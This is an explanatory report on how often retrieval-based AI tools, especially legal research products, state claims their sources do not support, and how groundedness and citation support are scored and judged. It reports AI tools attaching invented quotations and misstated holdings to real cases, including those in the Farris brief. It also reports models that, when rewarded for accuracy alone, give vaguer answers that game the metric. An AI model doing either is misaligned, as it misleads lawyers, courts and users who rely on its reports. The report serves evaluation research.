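Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, assembled 202 questions. Eighty were general questions of law, including some from bar exam preparation, 70 had answers that depended on the place or date, 22 rested on a false premise, and 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion. The team registered the questions publicly before the test so that nobody could accuse it of keeping only those the tools got wrong. Between March and May 2024, it put the questions to Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI, and GPT-4, which had no documents to work from.

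An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. Refusals and correct answers without citations counted as incomplete. This definition of hallucination is stricter than ordinary groundedness in one respect, because an answer failed if it relied on an overruled or inapplicable case, even if it reported the case accurately. It is more lenient about omissions, because a partly correct answer counted as correct. An answer that left out an exception was not penalized, whereas the British government's testers marked incomplete answers down.

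The researchers labelled every answer by hand. Another person, who had seen only the written instructions, then relabelled 48 of the answers and agreed with the original label 85.4% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.77. This is good agreement for legal judgements of this difficulty, though the two labels still differed for about one answer in seven.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
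|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

GPT-4 hallucinated more often than any of the three, so access to the databases probably helped. But the comparison is a little unfair to GPT-4, because it was instructed to cite cases and not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", which would have encouraged it to guess.

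Ask Practical Law AI looks as safe as Lexis+ AI in the last column mainly because so many of its answers were incomplete. It searches guides written by Thomson Reuters lawyers and has no direct access to cases or statutes. Among complete answers, nearly half of Practical Law's contained a hallucination, compared with about 44% of Westlaw's and 21% of Lexis's. On that measure, Magesh and colleagues found neither Practical Law nor Westlaw significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4. Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis, which left more room for mistakes and gave lawyers more to check.

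### How a real case comes to support a false claim

All three tools listed the documents they had retrieved, so the researchers could compare the list with the answer and infer what had gone wrong. A wrong answer could have several causes.

| Share of hallucinated answers with this cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
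| Authority did not apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreement with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Legal terms can closely resemble each other but be unrelated. When asked to define the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns defendants who were mistaken about the facts while doing something immoral, Lexis+ AI relied on a source that defined the unrelated term "moral turpitude". Another question asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. Lexis+ AI offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real case by a different judge. The search had probably matched the word "judge" and the surname of the plaintiff, William Luther. The tool should have abstained, but a similarity search always returns the closest match, and the model based its answer on that result.

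A subtler error is to present an overruled case as good law. Lexis+ AI did this with a rule from *Arturo D.* about searching a driver's car, citing *People v. Lopez*, the decision that overturned *Arturo D.* A search for the rule could easily find *Lopez*, since a court has to discuss a rule to overturn it.

Legal databases have long used citators to mark cases that later courts have overruled. But a citator checks only the cited case, so it can miss an error elsewhere in the answer. In a trial run before the main test, Lexis+ AI applied the "undue burden" standard for abortion laws, which the Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022. The answer linked to *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, which merely described the old standard. No court had overturned *Reynolds*, and it carried a positive citator symbol.

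Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without any citation. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software wrote the sentence first, added citations afterwards, and suppressed any case with a red flag. If they are right, the safeguard left the claim in place but hid the case that had shaped it, which is a failure of citation faithfulness. A lawyer who saw the flagged case would have known to distrust the rule.

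Sometimes the search found the right case but the model misinterpreted it. Westlaw's tool described the Supreme Court in *Robers v. United States* as treating a lender's receipt of collateral as a return of part of the loan money, when the Court held the opposite. The tool also credited a court with recognising players' intellectual property in the online game Second Life, when the court was only describing an announcement by the game's owner. A lawyer who opened that opinion would have found almost the same words as in the answer, and would have had to read the surrounding text to see whose position they were.

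### The vendors' case, and what has changed since

LexisNexis released a second version of its tool after the tests and restated its position: "our promise is not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". This defends a narrow claim that the study had never disputed for most answers, and it doesn't help a lawyer whose linked case contradicts the tool's answer. Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access to the Westlaw tool, so the study's first release evaluated the company on Practical Law alone. The company granted access after those results came out, and the Westlaw tool hallucinated about twice as often as Practical Law.

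Magesh and colleagues concede that they chose difficult questions and that their percentages do not estimate how often the tools fail in everyday use. A vendor could more fairly object on these grounds, but hard questions were appropriate because the researchers wanted to test whether RAG had solved the problem, as the advertisements said.

The 17% and 33% figures are now out of date because LexisNexis has released a new version, Thomson Reuters launched CoCounsel Legal in August 2025, and the underlying models have improved greatly. Researchers still quote them in late 2026, mainly because little has replaced them. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) reviewed the research on legal AI tools and found that evaluations appear slowly, measure different tasks, and each cover particular products at one moment.

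### United States v. Farris

The best-documented failure of a newer product occurred in a criminal appeal, *United States v. Farris* (2026). John Farris had pleaded guilty in Kentucky, and the trial judge increased his sentencing level because he had led others in drug trafficking. His court-appointed lawyer, Steven Howe, appealed against the increase. According to the Sixth Circuit's opinion, the judges came to suspect Howe's briefs partly because the main brief's file name was "CoCounsel Skill Results". When they checked the citations, they found three quotations that did not appear in the sources.

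| What the brief claimed | What the source contains |
|---|---|
| The official commentary on the sentencing guidelines says that "mere presence or knowledge" does not make someone a participant | No such sentence |
| In *Washington*, the court reversed a similar increase and called "simply facilitating the offense" insufficient | No such sentence, and the court upheld the increase |
| In *Anthony*, the court vacated an increase because the defendant had directed nobody | No such sentence. The court vacated the increase over a counting method, and the defendant had admitted directing others |

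All three authorities are real. Howe explained that a staff member had uploaded trial court documents to CoCounsel to produce a first draft, and that he had then worked on the file for six hours. He accepted that the AI had produced the false quotations and that he had failed to verify them. He had never been disciplined in his 40-year career.

The court held that citing real authorities did not excuse Howe, because a lawyer must verify both the citations and the propositions he submits. It added, citing Magesh and colleagues, that this remains true when the tool comes from a trusted legal publisher. Responsibility is much less settled when a member of the public acts on a chatbot's answer. The judges denied Howe payment for the appeal, sent the opinion to the circuit's chief judge to consider discipline, and notified the Kentucky Bar Association. They also removed him from the case and ordered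 new briefs from a new lawyer, so Farris had to wait longer for a decision on his sentence.

GopherCite's restriction to exact quotations would have prevented the false quotations, but not the two misstated holdings.

*Farris* shows that a legal publisher's tool can attach false statements to real cases, but not how often this happens. Nobody outside Thomson Reuters knows how many briefs lawyers draft with CoCounsel, and nobody knows how many contain errors that judges miss. In *Farris*, the file name helped expose the brief. Drafting a brief from uploaded files is also a different task from answering a research question, so the case is not a retest of the 2024 product.

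Other accounts describe the same kind of error. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) quotes a public defender who found that the AI tools from Westlaw and Lexis "often cite to cases that do not stand for the principles" in the answer. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) mentions a federal case from October 2026 in which the person who wrote the filings conceded that they contained unchecked legal propositions from Westlaw's AI. It also cites a public tracker with 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. That total cannot serve as an error rate for legal research tools either, since most of the reported incidents involved general chatbots when the count was just over 400.

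### Newer tests

*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026), by Afane, Hariri and colleagues at Stanford, is the nearest thing to a follow-up on the same vendors. It tested tools that Westlaw and LexisNexis sell for comparing statutes across all 50 states, using 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance and an answer key that government lawyers had compiled. Westlaw's tool got 58% right and Lexis+ AI got 64%. Answering "yes" every time would have scored 50%.

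Westlaw's tool produced 596 false positives, reporting laws that did not exist. When asked whether states may deduct food stamp debts from unemployment benefits, for example, it pointed to provisions on child support. Lexis+ AI made the opposite error, finding only 29% of the existing laws. Half its answers to 24 questions also changed when the researchers asked about three states at a time instead of all 50.

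These scores call for some caution. Westlaw's tool accepted only 300 characters per question, so the researchers had to cut most of the context. Some of the researchers had also built a rival tool, STARA, which scored 83%. STARA's score rose to 92% after they found that the government lawyers had overlooked 135 provisions, but they did not correct the other scores in the same way. In a sample of 47 apparent false positives from Westlaw, only five were correct. If that sample is typical, a full correction would add about four points to Westlaw's 58%.

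The newer evidence on case law comes from systems that researchers built themselves. For *CanLegalRAGBench*, Zhao, Taranukhin and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to write 532 questions based on real Canadian decisions, and paid law students and a paralegal to answer them. They then split the answers of three RAG systems into individual claims and found that 23% to 29% had no support in the retrieved documents. When the researchers gave the models the right decisions directly, 20% to 25% of the claims were still unsupported, so better searching alone would have helped only slightly.

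Many of those unsupported claims were harmless. The team examined 25 from each of two set-ups and judged 40% in one and 58% in the other to be real hallucinations, such as a misapplied legal test or "may not" in place of "shall not". The rest were reasonable summaries or background. The team therefore estimated that between 8% and 29% of all claims were hallucinations. The lower figure is 40% of the roughly 20% of claims that lacked support in the best case. For the upper figure, the team counted every unsupported claim from the worst system as a hallucination. The models were small or inexpensive, and well below the best available in 2026.

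One of the questions shows why the search is difficult. A user asked what she could do about a former partner who kept coming into her house. Two of the systems retrieved a murder case in which police had entered the home of the accused. The passage was also about unwelcome entry, but the roles were reversed, so it was useless to her.

A legal tool's error rate also depends on whether one counts claims or answers. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested eight systems on European data protection law and a national civil code. On data protection, 1.5% of the claims made by the best system, which used GPT-5, were unsupported or contradicted. But its answers averaged almost 18 claims, and 20% of the answers contained at least one such error. That is close to the rate of about 24% expected if each of 18 claims independently had a 1.5%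 chance of error (1 − 0.985¹⁸). Across all eight systems and both bodies of law, the share of affected answers ranged from 8% to 48%. The paper also reports rates for contradicted claims alone, but these are unreliable because several exceed the rates for contradicted and unsupported claims combined, which is impossible under the paper's definitions.

Das and colleagues found high hallucination rates on questions with a false premise, but the commercial tools tested in 2024 answered such questions more accurately than any other type. Both studies used few of these questions and they tested different systems, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

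Only one randomised trial has measured how a legal RAG product affects finished legal work, which matters more to clients than the tool's raw answers. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) gave upper-level law students six tasks typical of junior lawyers' work, to complete with Vincent AI (a RAG tool), with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, or without AI. Both tools improved the quality of the work, and productivity rose by 50% to 130% on five of the six tasks. The reasoning model deepened the students' analysis but, according to AI World's *Legal AI past the productivity question* (2026), introduced new hallucinations. Students using Vincent AI produced about as many hallucinations as students without AI.

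This is the most encouraging result for grounding in legal work. It is compatible with the bad scores elsewhere because the students could correct or discard the tool's output. But it does not isolate the effect of retrieval, since the two products differed in many other ways. o1-preview also dates from 2024.

### Checking that a case exists and checking what it holds

Software can check some parts of a citation much more easily than others. Howe's brief cited *Washington* at "715 F.3d", which means volume 715 of a series of printed decisions. A program can check that the case exists by looking up the volume and page and comparing the name, and it can check a quotation by searching the decision for those words. Both tests have a definite answer, and a simple text search would have caught all three false quotations in *Farris*.

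To check the holding, a person or model must read the decision, separate the ruling from the surrounding arguments and history, and compare it with the claim. The claim that *Washington* reversed the increase has the right names and subject but the wrong outcome. Even an accurate account of the holding may not be enough. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a source supports a legal claim only for a given jurisdiction, date, court and stage of proceedings. Much of that information is outside the cited document, such as whether a later case has overruled the decision.

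Liu, Stammbach and Henderson measured how well AI models check legal citations in *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026). They planted errors in excerpts from real appeal briefs, added false case summaries written by older models, and gave five models access to search tools. All but the weakest model found more than 80% of the invented cases and mismatched names. GPT-5 caught 95% of altered quotations, 83% of misrepresented holdings and 53% of wrong page numbers.

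The 83% probably overstates how well the checker works. Many of the misrepresented holdings came from a set of 300 summaries, 258 of which were false, so a model that flagged every summary would have scored well on them. About six in ten of GPT-5's warnings were false alarms, and the proportion would be higher in a real brief with few errors. A different set-up, Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, was right in 76% of its warnings but found only 63% of the errors.

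Even checking whether a citation is genuine requires a complete database. The models in this test used CourtListener, a free collection of American decisions, which lacked 132 of the genuine citations. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of those as false, and GPT-5 flagged 25%. CourtListener also has no information on whether a case is still good law. Lawyers who subscribe to Westlaw or Lexis can get that from a citator, but people who represent themselves, who are the most likely to rely on a chatbot, usually can't.

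People must do the remaining work, and it is slow. Zhao and colleagues had expected their experts to judge retrieved documents faster than they had written answers from scratch. But the experts had written answers to eight questions in two to three hours, and judging the documents took them more than an hour per question. They were checking results from several systems at once, so one lawyer using one tool would have less to read. Magesh and colleagues recommend these tools for the start of research, where a wrong lead wastes a few minutes. A lawyer who intends to file the answer in court has to read the cases.

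## How groundedness and citation support are scored

Nobody can read every source behind a system that answers thousands of questions a day, so researchers have developed a procedure for checking answers against their sources that people or software can repeat. The evaluator splits an answer into claims, finds the evidence for each claim, decides whether the evidence supports it, and combines the verdicts into a score. Two evaluators who carry out these steps differently can give the same answer very different scores.

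### Claims, evidence and verdicts

Suppose the staff-handbook assistant retrieves four passages for a question about parental leave:

- Passage 1: "Employees must give eight weeks' written notice before parental leave."
- Passage 2: "Employees who are adopting need give only two weeks' notice."
- Passage 3: "Parental leave lasts up to 26 weeks."
- Passage 4: "Employees must send all leave notices to Human Resources."

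It replies: "You must give eight weeks' notice before parental leave [1]. If you are adopting, two weeks is enough [2][4]. Parental leave lasts up to 26 weeks [1]. Send your notice to Human Resources in writing [1][4]. Your manager cannot refuse the leave [4]."

Splitting is easy here because each sentence makes one claim. But the assistant could have written, "You must give eight weeks' notice, and your manager cannot refuse." An evaluator who scores whole sentences would mark all of that unsupported, while one who splits it would find one supported claim and one unsupported claim. Each claim must also keep the context needed to judge it. An evaluator can't check "It lasts 26 weeks" without working out what "it" refers to, and "two weeks is enough" is wrong for most employees without the condition about adopting.

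Evaluators check citation support against the cited passages alone, but they check groundedness against everything the system supplied to the model, which may require first finding the passage that matches each sentence. Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026), in *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, tested this matching step by mixing each answer's own passages with five decoys that shared many of its words. Ranking passages by shared words put a decoy first for 22.5% of sentences, and comparing meanings with embeddings reduced this to 6.6%. A correct match shows only where a sentence probably came from, so the evaluator still has to decide whether the passage supports it.

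The evidence can support a claim, contradict it or not address it. Passage 2 would contradict a claim that adopting employees must give eight weeks' notice. None of the four passages addresses whether a manager can refuse leave, so a claim about that is unsupported, even though it might be true under employment law. Many scores don't distinguish contradicted claims from unaddressed ones, but the difference matters to an operator. A contradiction means the model got the retrieved rule wrong, while an unaddressed claim may mean it added something from its training.

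### From human raters to automatic judges

The human standard for these verdicts is Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), which Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. Raters first decide whether they can understand the statement in its context. If they can, they judge whether it would be right to say "According to this source, [statement]." The researchers tried the method on answers in conversations, summaries and descriptions of tables. AIS tests only whether the source supports the statement, so the Bonn answer taken from an outdated text would pass.

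In 2023 several research groups published ways to automate this judgement. Some used an entailment model, usually a fairly small language model trained to read two texts and decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. Its verdict can be written as *E*(*P*, *s*), which is 1 if text *P* supports claim *s* and 0 if it does not. If *D* is everything supplied to the model and the answer makes *n* claims, then:

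Groundedness = [*E*(*D*, *s*₁) + *E*(*D*, *s*₂) + … + *E*(*D*, *s*ₙ)] / *n*

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023) applied entailment to citations in a benchmark called ALCE. It scores sentence by sentence. If *C*ᵢ is the set of passages cited for sentence *s*ᵢ, then:

Citation recall = [*E*(*C*₁, *s*₁) + *E*(*C*₂, *s*₂) + … + *E*(*C*ₙ, *s*ₙ)] / *n*

A sentence with no citation scores 0. Citation recall therefore measures how much of the answer has adequate citations. Citation precision measures how many of the citations are useful:

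Citation precision = citations that count / all citations

A citation *c* counts if it meets two conditions. First, the passages cited for the sentence must together support it, so *E*(*C*ᵢ, *s*ᵢ) = 1. Second, *c* must either support the sentence alone or be needed for the cited passages to support it together. Under the second condition, two passages that each supply half of the evidence can both count.

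A system could cite every document after every sentence. Its citation recall would then equal its groundedness, but its precision would usually be very low and readers would have no idea where to look. Researchers therefore often combine the two measures, as *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (2024) does with the citation F1 score:

Citation F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

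ALCE scores correctness separately, by checking how many of the known answers appear in the response. Its entailment model could not detect partial support, which is one reason its citation precision scores matched human labels less often (78%) than its citation recall scores (85%).

FActScore, also from 2023, divides text into smaller pieces than sentences. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) describes how it breaks a text into "atomic" claims, each stating one fact, and checks them against a knowledge source. Researchers have typically applied it to biographies. "She was born in Leeds in 1970 and became a judge" would yield three facts. For each answer:

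FActScore = supported atomic facts / all atomic facts

The evaluator then averages this over all the answers. The formula is similar to the one for groundedness, but the evidence is a reference source the evaluator chose, such as Wikipedia, which the model may never have seen. FActScore therefore comes closer to measuring correctness, at least where the reference source is right.

RAGAS, which Es and colleagues published in 2024, gives the work to a general-purpose language model. The model lists the statements in an answer, then decides whether the retrieved passages support each one:

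RAGAS score = statements judged supported / all statements

The RAGAS metric called "faithfulness" measures groundedness. It does not require a human-written answer for comparison, so an operator can run it on real users' questions.

*A Unified Evaluation Spine for LLMs and Agentic Systems* (Arora, Avaiya and colleagues, 2026) reports that current tools for evaluating RAG, such as RAGAS and TruLens, mostly rely on judged groundedness and measures of the retrieved passages. The paper's own software also offers cheaper scores based on shared words, but keeps them separate from the judged scores so that nobody averages the two. If the software cannot read a judge's verdict, it records an error, because a zero would make the tested system look worse than it was. Entailment models remain in use partly because they are cheap. Ding and colleagues found that a prompted language model cost about 100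 times as much, though none of the cheaper scorers they tested was reliably near the best on every dataset.

### The handbook answer, scored

The assistant's five sentences contain seven citations.

| Claim and its citations | Supported by any supplied passage? | Supported by the cited passages? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks' notice [1] | Yes | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| Two weeks if adopting [2][4] | Yes | Yes | 1 of 2 |
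| Leave lasts up to 26 weeks [1] | Yes | No | 0 of 1 |
| Send written notice to Human Resources [1][4] | Yes | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| The manager cannot refuse [4] | No | No | 0 of 1 |
| **Total** | **4 of 5** | **3 of 5** | **4 of 7** |

Groundedness is 80%, citation recall is 60% and citation precision is about 57%, which gives a citation F1 of about 59%. The claim about 26 weeks is grounded in passage 3 but cites passage 1, so it lowers only the citation scores. Passage 2 fully supports the second sentence, so the extra citation to passage 4 doesn't count toward precision. The fourth sentence needs both of its citations, because passage 1 says that notice must be in writing and passage 4 says where to send it.

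The claim about the manager could do the most harm, because an employee who believes it may book flights before anyone approves her leave. But it lowers the groundedness score by only 20 points, the same as an unsupported remark about the colour of the form would. The assistant could also raise its score to 90% without removing the error by copying five more sentences from the handbook, because nine of its ten claims would then be grounded.

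An all-or-nothing test prevents this by passing an answer only if every claim has support. In the notation above, it multiplies the verdicts instead of averaging them, so a single 0 makes the product 0. The handbook answer therefore fails with or without the extra sentences.

The choice also affects comparisons between systems. Suppose two assistants each write five answers of five claims, and each makes five unsupported claims in total. The first puts one in every answer, and the second puts all five in a single answer. Both have an average groundedness of 80%, but none of the first assistant's answers pass the all-or-nothing test, while four of the second's do. The second assistant is probably safer for a user who will act on whatever she reads, even though one of its answers is entirely unsupported.

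All-or-nothing scoring penalises a harmless flourish as severely as an invented legal right. It also penalises long answers, which have more chances to fail. An operator who publishes both figures, along with the average number of claims per answer, gives readers a much better idea of the risk.

### FACTS Grounding: one document, several judges

FACTS Grounding is a prominent all-or-nothing test of groundedness. People wrote its 1,719 prompts (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*). Each contains a document from the web, a request that calls for a long answer, and an instruction to use only that document. The subjects are finance, technology, retail, medicine and law. One prompt supplies a French hospital's study of pregnancy after 40 and asks for a summary of the outcomes for three kinds of complication. The documents average about 2,500 tokens, or somewhat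 under 2,000 words, and the longest has 32,000 tokens. Half of the prompts are public. Kaggle, a data-science platform owned by Google, runs the tests and keeps the other half private, which makes it harder for developers to train their models on the questions.

A model could do well on such a test by giving answers that contain almost no information. If asked why a company's revenue fell, it might answer, "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." This answer is supported by the document but useless. The benchmark therefore uses automatic judges to check whether each answer addresses the request, and it counts those that do not as failures. In the original version, an answer was disqualified only if all three judges rejected it. Disqualification lowered the models' scores by 1% to 5% and moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second.

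This check catches only the emptiest answers. In the original version, the judges saw the request and the answer but not the document, because their ratings then agreed better with human labels. This meant they could not detect, for example, that an answer had left out an exception to a rule in the document.

The danger of evasive answers grows when developers use these scores to train models. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) compared several ways of rewarding models during training. Rewarding one model for factual accuracy alone raised its grounding accuracy from 24% to 47%, but its coverage of the expected content fell from 23% to 14%, and its answers shrank from about 21 claims to 15. Rewarding a different model for coverage alone had the opposite effect, nearly doubling its number of claims and lowering its grounding accuracy from 15% to 8%. A model can improve on either measure by getting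 worse on the other, so an operator has to track both.

After the eligibility check, the judges test groundedness. Jacovi and colleagues tried seven sets of instructions and kept, for each judge, the set that best matched human verdicts. The instructions chosen for two of the judges have them label each sentence as supported, unsupported, contradictory, or not needing evidence. In the example given in these instructions, a text says only that apples are red and bananas are yellow. "Bananas are green" contradicts the text, "Bananas are cheaper than apples" is unsupported, and "Enjoy your fruit!" needs no evidence. An answer fails if it contains even one unsupported or contradictory claim.

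Each judge scores a model by the percentage of its answers that the judge passes, and the benchmark averages these scores. The first version used three judges, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because models tend to favour their own output, here by about 3%. The judges also differed in strictness, so a groundedness score from only one would have depended on which was chosen. Before disqualifications, Gemini passed 70.8% of OpenAI o1-mini's public answers, Claude 63.1% and GPT-4o 50.2%.

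### The second version and its results

In December 2025 Google released a second version as part of a suite of four benchmarks. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) keeps the same prompts but replaces the judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 and revises the judges' instructions. The other three benchmarks test answers from memory, answers about images, and answers that require a web search. The overall FACTS Score is the plain average of the four. The table shows six of the 15 models tested.

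| Model | Grounding | Search | FACTS Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.9% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% | 60.0% | 50.4% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 77.7% | 61.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 83.8% | 68.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% | 73.2% | 51.3% |
| OpenAI o3 | 36.2% | 74.8% | 52.0% |

Gemini 3 Pro has the highest FACTS Score, but it scored about five points lower on groundedness than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind's announcement, *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025), highlighted the new model's gains in search and memory and did not discuss the drop. A buyer choosing a model to answer questions from a staff handbook should look at the grounding score and ignore the average, since a good memory for trivia is of little use there and may even make the model more likely to go beyond the documents.

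The top four models for grounding all come from Google and OpenAI, which also made the two judges. Favouritism probably does not explain the whole gap, because Claude Opus 4.5 trails the fourth-placed model by seven points, more than twice the average bias in the first version, and OpenAI's o3 did very badly. But two judges from competing companies are a weaker safeguard than three judges from three companies, and two of the models in the table judged their own answers.

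The newsletter The Aggregate Digest reported in March 2026 that GPT-5.2 had taken the lead in grounding with 76.17%. Nearly a quarter of its answers therefore failed, although it had the right document every time. Its average per claim could still be high, as with the legal answers that Das and colleagues tested. If each answer contained ten independent claims, a model that grounded 97.3% of its claims would have about the same pass rate (0.973¹⁰ ≈ 76%).

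A FACTS Grounding score is hard to interpret without knowing the benchmark version and the judge models, and scores from different versions are not comparable. The tracking site LLM Stats lists a top score of 87.8% on its *FACTS Grounding* page, which Google reported for a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, apparently under the first version. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.2% on the same prompts under the second version. The released model may have differed from the preview, but stricter judging more likely explains most of the drop. Developers also change the judges. *Thomson* (2026), an August paper on the continued training of frontier models, used the 860 public prompts with Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judges.

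### When the system has to find its own documents

FACTS Grounding gives the model a readable document that contains the answer, so it cannot test whether a model abstains when the answer is missing. Jacovi and colleagues removed scanned files that software had garbled, along with requests that needed specialist knowledge, mathematics or complex reasoning. This was sensible for isolating one skill, but a deployed system has to handle all of these. The documents also come from the public web, so a model may have seen some of them in training. A high score therefore does not show whether the model used the document or its memory, and finding out requires experiments that change the documents.

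An answer can also get a high groundedness score when the search has failed. If the system misses the adoption rule and tells an adopting employee to give eight weeks' notice, citing passage 1, the answer scores 100% on groundedness, citation recall and citation precision. All three compare the answer only with passages the system found.

To detect that failure, an evaluator has to know which passages the search should have returned:

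Retrieval recall = needed passages found / all needed passages

The adopting employee's question needs passage 2, which the search did not return, so retrieval recall is zero. Measuring recall requires someone to identify the needed passages in advance, which takes far more work than asking a judge to compare an answer with the retrieved passages. Arora and colleagues reviewed the code of several evaluation tools and found that they often miscalculate average precision, a common measure of search quality, by dividing by the number of relevant passages found instead of the number that exist. If a question needs four passages and the search returns one of them in first place, the correct score is 25%, but the faulty version gives 100%.

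FACTS Search, another part of the suite, requires models to find their own material. Many of its 1,884 questions take several searches to answer, such as one asking for the earliest film written by the creator of *The Sopranos*. Every model uses the same search engine, so differences in scores come from how well the models search and use the results. Models rank quite differently on search than on grounding. OpenAI's o3 scored 74.8% on search but 36.2% on grounding, where Gemini 2.5 Pro did better.

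The two columns come from tests with different tasks, so the difference between them cannot be attributed to retrieval alone. Search questions have a short known answer, and a judge marks the response correct, incorrect or not attempted. The judge does not check whether the pages the model found support its answer, so a model could guess the right film after reading irrelevant pages and receive full marks. FACTS Grounding would catch an unsupported addition but does not require the model to search.

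An operator can cover the gap by testing its system twice on the same questions, first with passages that a specialist has picked and then with whatever the system retrieves. Errors in the first run come from the model, and additional errors in the second come mostly from the search. Zhao and colleagues' test on Canadian case law made this kind of comparison. The operator needs to check the second run for correctness and completeness as well as groundedness, or the adopting employee's answer will pass both times.

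## How reliable automatic scores and live filters are

Most groundedness scores come from automatic judges. Researchers test a judge by comparing its labels with people's labels for the same answers. They need to measure both the share of bad answers the judge catches and the share of good answers it wrongly flags, because a judge could catch every bad answer by flagging everything, or avoid false alarms by flagging nothing.

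### From RAGTruth to FaithJudge

Automatic detectors did poorly in early tests. RAGTruth, from 2024, contains answers, summaries and business descriptions by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and several open models, with human labels for the parts that the sources did not support. On that test, small models trained to detect errors could match or beat large general models. FaithBench, from 2025, was deliberately harder. It contains human-labelled summaries by ten models of 75 articles on which existing detectors often disagreed. Even the best detectors were only about 50% accurate, which is close to guessing.

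In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) retested detectors on RAGTruth and FaithBench. Most of the researchers worked at Vectara, which sells RAG software. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of bad summaries caught and the share of good ones passed, so guessing scores 50%. With its best prompt, GPT-4o reached 85.1% on RAGTruth's summaries. On FaithBench, the best existing method, which used OpenAI's o3-mini, reached only 68.8%.

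Their own method, FaithJudge, raised the FaithBench figure to 84.0% with the same model. It shows the judge nine other summaries of the same article, along with the errors people found in them. The judge then caught 322 of 396 summaries with contradicted or unsupported information (81%) and wrongly flagged 27 of 203 clean ones (13%).

Some of the improvement over the first FaithBench results comes from easier scoring. The 84.0% leaves out summaries that the labellers found questionable and "benign" ones, which added true information that was not in the article. The original test included both groups. FaithJudge flagged 34 of the 84 benign summaries and passed the other 50. That would be a problem for an operator who wants answers only from the approved corpus, since a true addition from the model's memory is still an unsupported claim.

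FaithJudge also needs human labels for other summaries of the same document. This suits a leaderboard, where every model summarises the same articles, but a live system answers from documents that nobody has labelled.

Vectara has run a public leaderboard since 2023, and it had covered more than 130 models by the time Tamber and colleagues wrote their paper. A small detection model called HHEM scores each model by the share of its summaries that contain hallucinations. Tamber and colleagues compared HHEM's ranking of ten models with the ranking from human labels. HHEM put 16 of the 45 possible pairs in the wrong order, and FaithJudge put six in the wrong order. To its credit, Vectara published this about its own product. It has since launched a harder leaderboard, which has over 7,700 articles instead of 1,000 because the leading models had bunched together at the top of the old one, according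 to Plushcap's *Introducing the Next Generation of Vectara's Hallucination Leaderboard*. HHEM still does the scoring. The extra articles reduce the effect of chance on the ranking, but they can't correct any consistent error in how HHEM scores one model's style.

### Longer documents and unfamiliar datasets

Half the articles on Vectara's original leaderboard had fewer than about 217 words, while a deployed system may have to check an answer against many pages. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) built a test with documents of up to 94,000 characters. It has 3,224 answers from three models, which 18 trained annotators labelled sentence by sentence. An answer counted as hallucinated if even one of its sentences contradicted the documents or said something they did not mention. About 35% of the answers failed, partly because the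 team had looked for questions on which one of the models did badly.

The team used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge. It caught 82.1% of the hallucinated answers, and 60.1% of the answers it flagged were in fact hallucinated. Together with its overall accuracy of 74.9%, these figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 29% of the answers without hallucinations. On RAGTruth's questions, the same judge caught 85.6% of the hallucinated answers and, by the same calculation, wrongly flagged about 20% of the others.

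Every detector did worse on long documents. Claude's F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of flags that were right, was 0.72 for documents of 1,000 to 5,000 characters and 0.62 for longer ones. The score of a small model the team had trained as a detector fell from 0.70 to 0.50.

Planted errors make a poor test. The same trained detector had an F1 score of 0.996 on HaluEval, a dataset of wrong answers that a model was told to write, but scored 0.67 on RAGTruth and 0.66 on the new test, where the errors arose naturally. A vendor's detection rate therefore means little unless the errors in the test came from ordinary use.

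Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and newer models are probably better judges. In 2024, large general models often did worse than small trained detectors, but by the time of Chen and colleagues' test, a well-instructed general model was about as good. This matters to operators because they can use a general model without collecting labels to train it.

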